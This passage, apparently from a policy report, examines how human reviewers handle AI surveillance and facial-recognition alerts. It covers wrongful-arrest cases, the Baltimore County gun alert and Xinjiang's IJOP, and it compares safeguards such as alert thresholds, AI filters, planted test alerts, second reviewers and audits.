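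If the complaint is right, the police failed to use the alibi to test the match, as they should have. An alibi is one of the few things that can show that a lookalike is innocent. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, describes the arrests in the area as failures by police who treated search candidates as probable cause.

Detroit's police chief, James White, similarly blamed investigative lapses, not faulty facial recognition, for a false arrest in 2023 (Michigan Public, *Detroit Police Chief says faulty police work, not facial recognition, to blame*, 2023). Officers had arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after the software suggested her and the victim then picked her photo from a line-up.

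White was right that officers should have investigated further, but he draws his distinction a little too sharply. Facial recognition picks people because they look like the suspect, so a witness who sees one of them in a line-up is more likely to choose them, even if they are innocent. Much of the witness's identification comes from the same resemblance as the facial recognition match, so it is not a fully separate piece of evidence.

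### A cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, handcuffed a 16-year-old student, Taki Allen, outside Kenwood High School after software reported a possible gun. Trained reviewers had already cancelled the alert. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times of these events.

| Time | What happened |
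|---|---|
| 7.04 pm | The software, Omnilert, sends an alert for review |
| 7.05–7.06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police liaison review and cancel it |
| 7.17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7.23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The review took two minutes at most and reached the right answer, but the result was not communicated effectively. Omnilert had sent the alert to five people from the school system and ten from the police, according to The Banner, a local news outlet that summarised an investigation by the state's inspector general for education. The principal opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the picture on a phone, which the inspector found could lead a user to miss the cancellation message. The principal saw that message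 only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

The alert also changed as people passed it on, and each person who repeats a false alert may make it sound more reliable. The officers went to the school because of a report about a person with a weapon, which sounds like something a witness saw, but the principal had seen only the software's images. Officers in England who received the same report might well have had lawful grounds for a search, even though the alert was false, because they can rely on what others tell them.

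WMAR-2 News describes body-camera footage in which officers order several people to the ground, then handcuff and search Allen. They removed the handcuffs once they knew he was unarmed, and showed him the picture from the alert. He had been holding a bag of crisps. The county police defended the officers' response, according to a newspaper report carried by ArcaMax. School officials said the software had worked as intended, which is true only in the sense that people are supposed to check its alerts for mistakes.

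The inspector attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, while a company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. The inspector also concluded that the software had shown no racial bias, since it considers only objects, but software that never records race can still make more mistakes about some groups than others. Allen's grandfather still believes that bias played a part, and asked whether the principal would have alerted the police if the students had been white.

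Omnilert had sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. But there is no sign that the reviewers were overloaded that evening. The case is more like an incident in the London trials in which officers on the street stopped people whose matches the control room had already rejected.

### What British inspectors found

HMICFRS, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, published its findings on retrospective facial recognition in November 2026. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by a company that sells face-comparison software, reports 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. That is about 216,000 searches, or almost 600 a day.

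The 74% does not measure accuracy, because a search can return a face even if the suspect is not in the database. CaraComp does not report how many of the matches were right or how many led to an arrest.

The inspectors found that officers had sometimes placed "excessive reliance" on possible matches without enough other checks. Lipps and Dillon allege the same mistake. Officers also failed to record some searches, so someone could become a suspect with no record of how, which makes a wrongful arrest harder to prevent or prove.

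Forces had also kept custody photos that they should have deleted. A search can wrongly match only people whose photos are in the database, so someone arrested years ago and never charged may remain at risk only because nobody removed the picture.

According to CaraComp, the inspectors found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. CaraComp also cites separate research which found that the best-performing system as of March 2025 wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. This compares two extreme groups, and the higher rate may still be low. But an officer who knows only a system's average precision may trust a match too much when the person belongs to a group that the system wrongly matches more often.

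Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025) reports that the inspectorate had itself told forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to search the available databases before closing any investigation. Police ran more than 250,000 searches in 2024. The two positions are compatible, since a lead is useful if someone checks it. But every additional search gives investigators more faces to rule out.

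Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that audits by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, found a similar weakness, with better compliance for live facial recognition than for retrospective searches. The ICO asked for improvements in training, records and accuracy checks. Retrospective searches may carry the greater risk of a long wrongful detention, although live cameras attract most of the public argument. The government announced new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog on 4 November in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

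### Matches made in the street

Some officers now run the search on a phone while the person stands in front of them. *Police use of facial recognition*, an official guide for England and Wales, calls this operator-initiated facial recognition. *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* (Wilding and Dathan, 2026) reports that UK forces are quietly adopting such apps before a possible national rollout.

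An officer who scans faces with a phone has some advantages over a reviewer in a control room, such as a clear view of the face and the chance to ask questions. But the officer has already stopped the person. The same officer also chooses whom to scan, checks the match and acts on it, so no second person can reject the match before it has consequences.

US immigration officers use a similar app, Mobile Fortify, which the news site 404 Media revealed in June 2025. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, later said that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had described a match as a "definitive" determination of someone's status. He said an officer could therefore disregard evidence of US citizenship, including a birth certificate. The Department of Homeland Security says the app is lawful, but Illinois and Chicago challenged its use in a lawsuit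 in January 2026.

If officers do follow the rule that Thompson described, their presence offers hardly any protection against a false match. A birth certificate is the kind of independent evidence that could expose the mistake.

### Detention at scale in Xinjiang

The largest documented use of software to select people for detention was in Xinjiang, a region of western China with a large Uyghur population. Police there used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which combined data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and official records. It flagged people as suspicious, and officials then investigated them.

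In 2019, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published a secret bulletin about this work in the week of 19 to 25 June 2017. The platform had flagged more than 24,000 people in southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's term for internment camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention. About two-thirds of the people flagged that week were interned or detained. The Chinese embassy in London called the leaked documents a fabrication.

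People were involved between a flag and detention in a camp, but their job was not to protect anyone from false alerts. The authorities were detaining people on a huge scale without trial, often for ordinary religious practice or for travelling abroad. A flag could be correct under the platform's rules and still give no reason to suspect a crime.

A week with more than 24,000 flags would leave little time to investigate each one, but the bulletin doesn't show that officials detained so many people because they were overloaded. With more time, they might have applied the same instructions more thoroughly. By contrast, the RATP's reviewers passed on 0.7% of their Olympic alerts. The difference has far more to do with what the authorities wanted from the review than with the number of alerts.

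### Too many alerts, or one match believed too readily

Human review can fail because there are too many alerts to check, or because someone believes a single match too readily. Lipps, Dillon and Woodruff were all arrested after retrospective searches. Investigators usually have days or weeks to follow up such a search, not seconds, and they could have checked where each person had been. None of the three cases shows that rapid alerts caused the mistake.

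The Lipps case is important evidence that alert volume is not the whole problem. A police force could halve its alerts and still jail the wrong person if its detectives regard a match as proof. Giving reviewers more time would not have helped Lipps, because the detective was mistaken about which photo had been searched.

But these cases do not show that high alert volume is harmless either. They did not arise from live control-room review, and they became known because people spent time in custody and had lawyers. Someone stopped for three minutes after a rushed review may never learn that software was involved, let alone sue. Volume may also have contributed in ways that nobody has reported. A detective with fifty open cases has less time to check an alibi, even with only one face match to review.

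We can't calculate how often false alerts lead to stops, arrests or detentions, because there is no national count of how many facial recognition searches US police ran or how many arrests followed. CBS News counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years. That count is surely too low, since it leaves out wrongly arrested people who couldn't prove where they were or who pleaded guilty to get out of jail.

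The Metropolitan Police reported "just one false alert" among almost half a million faces scanned in a live facial recognition pilot in Croydon, south London, but Statewatch, a civil liberties group, points out that the force had not released the full evaluation. To judge how well officers checked the alerts, we would also need to know how many they rejected, how many people they stopped and what happened to each person.

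No wrongful arrest in an EU country appears to have been publicly traced to a false AI alert. Police in the EU may use these systems less, or investigate matches more carefully. Such arrests may also have happened without anyone making the connection, because a report on a wrongful arrest could leave out the software, as the French tunnel report did.

### Remedies for a person wrongly held

Article 5 gives everyone arrested the right to be told promptly why. Someone held on suspicion of an offence must be brought promptly before a judge, and anyone detained can ask a court to decide whether the detention is lawful. These rights are most useful if the defence learns about the software early, because a lawyer can then ask which image the police searched, how many candidates it returned and what other evidence there is. In Lipps's case, the decisive evidence was bank records that her lawyers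 say were readily available.

Article 5 also guarantees compensation, but only to people whose detention violated the article. If the police had reasonable suspicion, the arrest was lawful under the Convention even if they had the wrong person. A careful officer who arrests someone because of a false alert from a very accurate system might therefore owe that person nothing under this rule.

Some countries go further. France compensates people for pre-trial detention that ends in an acquittal or without a trial, though this doesn't cover the first hours or days in police custody. Germany also compensates people for pre-trial detention later found to be unjustified, and in 2020 it set the rate for non-financial harm at €75 a day. At that rate, 163 days would come to €12,225, plus any proven financial losses. Lipps, who lost her home and car while in jail, is asking for far more, but she must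 win her case to get it.

The LED also entitles people to compensation for damage caused by unlawful processing of their data, so a claim could concern the search itself or a photo that the police should have deleted. People can also ask the police what data they hold about them and demand that it be corrected or erased. The police may restrict access to protect an investigation, but the person can then ask the data protection authority to check on their behalf.

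Erasure matters because a release does not necessarily end the suspicion. The charges against Lipps were dismissed without prejudice, so prosecutors can bring them again. Her lawyers have asked, without success, for a statement that she had no part in the fraud. If her photo stays in the database that produced the match, a later search could return it again.

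## Which safeguards make human review work better

A police force can prevent more wrongful stops by changing what reaches the reviewer, how the reviewer judges it and what officers must know before they act. Compensation and erasure come only after the stop. Each safeguard takes up staff time, causes some incidents to be missed, or does both. Researchers have tested very few of these safeguards on police alerts, so much of the evidence comes from fire detection, airport screening and computer security.

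### Sending reviewers fewer alerts

The cheapest safeguard is a higher alert threshold. In the hypothetical control room, moving from the medium to the high setting cut false alerts from 2,592 to 259 a day, but raised missed incidents from 2 to 8 out of 20. If a careful reviewer forwards 90% of true alerts and 5% of false ones, the change raises the share of forwarded alerts that are correct from 11% to 45%. A more elaborate safeguard should outperform a higher threshold to justify its price.

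Software can also wait before it sends an alert. Dumitru and Spînu (2026), in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, describe a system that reports fire or smoke only if the detection persists over several consecutive frames. In a test on 49 video clips, this reduced false alarms from 52% of the harmless clips to 4%, while the number of real cases detected fell from 24 of 24 to 23. Filters that judged single images by colour, size and confidence halved the false alarms but lowered detection from 90% to 54%. Waiting helps with brief errors, such as a reflection that vanishes after a moment, but not with a bench that the software keeps misidentifying. It may also cause the software to miss a single punch that is over before it can be confirmed.

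The same system merges repeated alarms if the camera, the type of event and the subject are the same. The bucket that could trigger 120 alerts an hour at the RATP would then take up one place in the queue. The subject has to match because otherwise an alarm about a second stranger at the same camera would be merged into the alert about the first. Behaviour detection can't always tell subjects apart, so reviewers should be able to open a merged alert and see every picture in it.

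A cap limits alerts to the number reviewers can check. Two reviewers who take a minute per check and should be busy no more than 80% of the time can handle 96 alerts an hour. When more arrive, the software holds back those with the lowest scores. The invented control room averages 109 an hour, so the cap would hold back about 13 in an ordinary hour and 230 in the rainy one. Some of the alerts held back would be real, and unless somebody counts and samples them, the cap only hides the backlog. With a cap, managers rather than a tired reviewer decide which alerts can wait. They decide in advance and can exempt alerts about people on the tracks. No police control room appears to have published a test of such a cap.

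### AI models that filter alerts

A second AI model can examine each alert and close the ones that look false. *Cerberus* (2025) describes a video system with two stages. The fast first stage keeps more than 95% of suspicious frames but also many normal ones. A slower vision-language model, which can describe pictures in words, then checks the remaining frames.

In *VESSI*, Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) tested four vision-language models on crime footage, with the aim of reducing the time police spend watching it. They asked each model questions such as whether a frame showed fighting, and compared its answers with their own labels for 5,909 frames.

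| Model | Share of relevant frames flagged | Share of other frames flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25% | 6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 78% | 55% |
| InstructBLIP | 95% | 82% |

None of the four models comes close to the careful reviewer's 90% and 5%. These figures slightly understate how well the models would work as filters, because an incident lasts for many frames and a filter needs to catch only one. Qwen2.5-VL flagged something in about two-thirds of the crime videos and cut viewing time by 85%. That could help a detective with a week of recordings, but a live control room could hardly accept missing a third of its incidents. All four models are small and no longer recent, and they judged each frame without seeing any movement, so current models may do considerably better.

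Results also depend on how the developer puts the question to the model and reads its answer. Thuau, Gran and colleagues (2026), in *Parser-Free VLM Verification for Federated Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, sent only the most suspicious quarter of video segments to a second model. They tried 14 ways of asking it for a written verdict, and only five improved on the first detector alone, none by much. For both models they tested, using the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" worked better than using its written answer. A police force should therefore repeat its tests whenever the supplier changes the model or the wording of the question.

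Tests in computer security are closer to the police case because the models filter alerts, not raw video. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly sorted 98 of 100 alerts, half of them real, and 34 of 35 in a second set, where it missed one of five real attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports worse results. A language model closed about 90% of the false alerts, but also 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts that showed a real attack. As a result, the analysts' queue no longer included 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the detector had found. This test is more like a control room because the model had to judge everything the detector produced over a day and a half, not a selected set.

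If a filter in the invented control room closed 90% of the false alerts and 40% of the true ones, it would leave 259 false alerts and 11 true ones. Raising the threshold left just as many false alerts and 12 true ones, with no second model to buy or maintain. The threshold figures are invented, so this doesn't prove that filters are useless, but a force should ask a supplier for this comparison on its own cameras.

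Somebody also has to check what the filter discards, which here would be about 2,340 alerts a day, seven of them real. A person who reviewed a random tenth would spend almost four hours a day and find about five real incidents a week, all of them too late. It is safer to have the filter move alerts that look false to the back of the queue, where reviewers open them when they have time.

Reviewers' decisions can also improve the software. *MonitorVLM-v2* (2026) describes a system that looks for safety violations in a mine. Its accuracy rose from 70% to 77% as developers added 500 human-verified examples to its training data in each of four rounds. In four months on ten cameras, the finished system and the people checking its alerts confirmed 89 violations, compared with 32 under the existing manual routine, which did not watch round the clock. Retraining in separate rounds, with a test before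 each release, would avoid most of the risk of the software changing unnoticed.

### Looking before seeing the label

Seeing the word "fight" on a screen leads reviewers to expect one. A control room can instead show the clip first, record what the reviewer sees and only then reveal what the software reported. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) suggests this method for tasks that are not urgent and gives the example of radiology, where some clinicians make an initial judgement before they see the AI's.

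Hiding the AI's verdict may help only a little when reviewers compare faces. In Fysh and Bindemann's study, correct verdicts helped students with mismatched pairs more than wrong ones hurt them, so hiding all verdicts would have lowered overall accuracy on those pairs. The method probably helps more with fights and "suspicious" behaviour, where a label can change how an ambiguous scene looks. It adds a few seconds to each check, and longer if the reviewer must search a crowded hall for one bag, so it makes no sense for alerts about a person on the tracks.

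### Quotas, rotation and planted alerts

In May 2026 the EDPS published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, a self-assessment list for EU institutions. The checklist sets no numbers, but it covers whether reviewers have a maximum workload for each shift, whether they are free of other tasks while reviewing, and whether they rotate between tasks so that checking doesn't become a habit. It also calls for "cool-down" periods after demanding decisions.

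In the invented control room, at 48 checks an hour and six hours of screen time in an eight-hour shift, the quota would be 288 alerts. The 2,610 daily alerts would then take ten shifts instead of the six that two reviewers now work between them. The evidence for paying for the extra shifts is indirect. People notice fewer mismatched faces late in a long session, but nobody seems to have measured how long a police reviewer can work before accuracy drops. A quota also needs a rule for alerts above the limit, or reviewers will reach it early and leave later alerts unopened.

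The people in Faas and colleagues' workshops wanted two cheaper improvements: a clear description of their role and contact with others doing the same job. The RATP's reviewers already had some of that contact, because they worked in pairs when they were unsure.

Airports keep baggage screeners alert with planted threats. Software inserts a fictional weapon into an X-ray image and immediately shows the screener whether they caught it. A control room could do the same with staged incidents. Adding fifty a day to the hypothetical queue would raise the share of alerts that show a real or staged incident from 0.7% to 2.6%, which should help because people overlook very rare things. Reviewing them would take about 50 minutes a day. After a week, the operator would know what share of staged incidents its reviewers catch, to within about three percentage points if that share is near 90%. For recent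 uses of live facial recognition, where nearly every alert is right, the operator should plant wrong matches instead.

Regulators disagree on whether to test reviewers with deliberate errors during live work. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, recommends a "forced error" mode that produces deliberate mistakes, but only in test environments, because in live use it could cause a real error. The EDPS accepts planted anomalies as long as they harm neither the people concerned nor the reviewers' performance. The danger depends on who receives the alerts. If reviewers can only refer alerts to a command post, the software can stop a test alert before it leaves the reviewers' room. In Baltimore County, where the same alert went to fifteen people's devices, a planted gun alert could have sent armed police to a school.

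### What a second reviewer adds

A second check can remove most of the false alerts that get past the first. If every alert in the hypothetical control room needs approval from two careful reviewers who make mistakes independently, 81% of the true alerts and 0.25% of the false ones get through. That leaves 14.6 true alerts and 6.5 false ones, so 69% of the approved alerts are true.

Independence here means that the second reviewer is no more likely to accept a false alert when the first has accepted it. If the second instead repeats half of the first's wrong acceptances, 64.8 false alerts get through, and only 18% of the alerts both accept are correct.

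| Arrangement | True alerts passed on per day | False alerts passed on per day | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One careful reviewer | 16.2 | 129.6 | 11% |
| High threshold, one reviewer | 10.8 | 13.0 | 45% |
| AI filter, one reviewer | 9.7 | 13.0 | 43% |
| Two reviewers, independent mistakes | 14.6 | 6.5 | 69% |
| Two reviewers, half of the mistakes shared | 14.6 | 64.8 | 18% |

Two reviewers may make the same mistake because the second trusts the first, particularly a senior colleague, or because both had the same training or are looking at the same blurred picture. The EDPS distinguishes a sequential check, in which the second person reviews the first one's decision, from a parallel one, in which neither knows what the other decided. A parallel check stops the reviewers from influencing each other, but both can still mistake a lookalike for the wanted person if they see the same picture.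 The "separate" verification that the AI Act requires for face matches, unless a law exempts the police, therefore doesn't guarantee that their mistakes will be independent. Giving the second reviewer another camera angle or a better photo would help more than having the two work separately.

A full parallel check, in which a second reviewer also checks every alert, would double the work, adding 2,610 checks a day. A sequential check adds only the 146 alerts that the first reviewer accepted, which takes less than two and a half hours a day. A sensible compromise is to mix those with an equal number of alerts that the first reviewer dismissed, and hide the first reviewer's decisions from the second. This takes under five hours a day and also shows how many real incidents the first reviewer is dismissing.

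Requiring both reviewers to agree always loses some true alerts. Here the second reviewer rejects 1.6 real incidents a day that the first would have passed on. Together with the two that the software missed and those the first reviewer rejected, this means help goes to fewer than 15 of the 20 real incidents. Where delay endangers a victim, as in the tunnel, one reviewer's acceptance should be enough to send help. Requiring agreement makes more sense for a face match, because a mistake harms the person stopped. The EDPS checklist also includes a set procedure for when reviewers disagree and a record of how often they do.

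All these results depend on the reviewers' accuracy, and the assumption that each accepts only 5% of false alerts may be optimistic. According to *SIR-Bench* (2026), experienced computer security analysts catch about 85–90% of real attacks but reject only 70–80% of false alerts. If each control-room reviewer accepted 25% of false alerts, only 8% of the alerts that two reviewers both accepted would be correct, even if their mistakes were independent.

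### Other evidence before a stop or an arrest

Corroboration works like a second reviewer but is more likely to be independent, because it doesn't come from the same picture. After one careful reviewer has checked the alerts, one true alert remains for every eight false ones. Finding a fact that is eight times as likely to turn up for a real incident as for a false alert makes the odds even. A platform worker's report of a fight is probably much stronger evidence than that.

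Officers can watch someone on the basis of an alert alone, but a stop should require something a person has seen at the scene or on the video, and an arrest should require evidence connecting that person to an offence. Detroit's police accepted a rule of this kind in 2024, when the city settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom officers had wrongly arrested after a face match. They may no longer arrest anyone on a match alone, or on a match followed only by a photo line-up, as happened to Porcha Woodruff.

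Looking for more evidence before acting on an alert takes time, and some guilty people will get away while officers do it. The harm is usually small in a retrospective search but can be too great when the alert is for a possible gun.

### Reasons, audits and the power to stop

AESIA recommends that a system record both what it proposed and what the person finally did. Such a record would have shown a defence lawyer in the French tunnel case that an alert came first. Requiring a written reason for every decision would be a mistake, though, because ten extra seconds per alert would give the two reviewers 127 minutes of work an hour, and they have only 120 between them. Reviewers could instead write reasons only for accepted alerts, which would take about 24 minutes a day, and use a single keystroke to record why they dismissed the rest.

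An audit has to cover dismissed alerts as well as accepted ones. The EDPS checklist gives a 10% sample of logs as an example. Dismissed alerts take a lot of work to audit, because a careful reviewer dismisses 2,464 a day and fewer than two of them are real. Checking a random 10% would find one wrongly dismissed alert every five or six days. The EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the software's confidence is low, and points out that sampling finds harm only after it has happened.

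Agreement rates are easy to calculate but hard to interpret. The EDPS reports that an external audit of VioGén, which assesses the risk of domestic violence in Spain, found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. The police may have trusted the system blindly, or its recommendations may have been good. Planted alerts can help to show which is true, because the auditor knows the right answer.

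Reviewers also need a way to stop a system that is going wrong. The EDPS calls this "stop-the-line" authority and says nobody should suffer for using it. AESIA wants a way to deactivate the system immediately and a plan for continuing the work without it. The French reviewers wanted only to be able to switch off individual cameras.

A long run of false alerts would be a poor reason to let reviewers switch off a camera. In the invented control room, 50 alerts in a row contain no real incident 71% of the time, even if everything works as designed. The number of alerts is a better sign of a problem. An average camera there sends about nine a day, so one that sends 50 in an hour needs attention. Switching it off leaves a blind spot that the command post has to know about.

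### Can a duty to review make things worse?

Ben Green (2021), a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies require. As a result, he says, the policies create a false sense of security, which legitimises flawed algorithms and lets agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause. On this view, requiring someone to check every alert can do damage by making lawmakers willing to approve a system they would otherwise have rejected.

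Workload is part of Green's argument. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him as saying that overseers are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

Green wants institutions to take over much of the oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. For a control room, suitable evidence would be a trial with planted alerts at the expected volume, including the busiest hour. The trial would measure how many false alerts reviewers accept and how many real ones they dismiss.

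The EDPS largely agrees. It warns that relying on people as the last safeguard can legitimise defective systems, and calls for institutional checks such as public evaluation before use. In its checklist, it adds that a system which needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm should not go into production until its designers have fixed the problem. The invented control room fails that test, because people have to dismiss more than 99% of its alerts. But the test would rule out almost any search for rare events if applied too literally. A regulator should also ask what happens when the reviewer makes a mistake, because a wrong face match that gets through can put someone in a cell, while a false alert caused by a puddle is only a nuisance if a reviewer can dismiss it in two seconds.

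One reply to Green is that review does remove errors. Reviewers removed the wrong matches among airline passengers and the irrelevant reports at Germany's BKA, and even the London officers did somewhat better than the software alone would have. Green himself cites staff who overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. This supports keeping reviewers in systems already in use, but it doesn't justify buying a bad system on the grounds that people will review its output.

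Human review also assigns responsibility, because a named officer who accepts an alert can be asked why. This is useful if the officer had a real chance to get the decision right. The EDPS warns against making reviewers scapegoats, and suggests asking why the system produced an unmanageable number of alerts before asking why one person missed something. The managers who set the alert threshold and staffing level should be held responsible for the number of alerts awaiting review.

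Green's own proposal also has a weakness, which the French trial illustrates. The trial had parliamentary approval, an independent evaluation and an end date, yet Parliament considered extending it without knowing how much the software had missed. Public approval therefore adds little unless the law also says what evidence the operator must produce, and requires use of the software to end if the operator doesn't produce it.

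### A ban or a narrower use

A ban prevents every false alert, but it also prevents the true ones, including the one about the person on the Eurostar tracks. It is the better choice if reviewers can't correct the system's errors. A reviewer can see whether someone is in a tunnel, but can't check whether software has correctly read an intention in a stranger's face. The EDPS takes this position on emotion recognition in recruitment, saying organisations should reject it outright.

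For most other alerts, limiting what the system detects is more promising. SNCF could have dropped alerts for abandoned objects and kept those for intrusions. Over its six events, that would have removed 629 of 1,522 alerts and raised the share that were correct from 57% to 74%. The removed alerts would have included 206 correct ones, but most of those were probably for things like cleaning equipment.

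An operator can also use AI alerts on fewer cameras. Suppose 30 of the invented control room's 300 cameras cover the places where 15 of the 20 daily incidents happen. At the medium threshold, those 30 would send 259 false alerts and 13.5 true ones a day. That is the same number of false alerts as all 300 cameras would send at the high threshold, but more true ones. One reviewer could handle that volume with time to spare. The other five incidents would go undetected unless staff or passengers reported them, as happens now wherever nobody is watching the screen.
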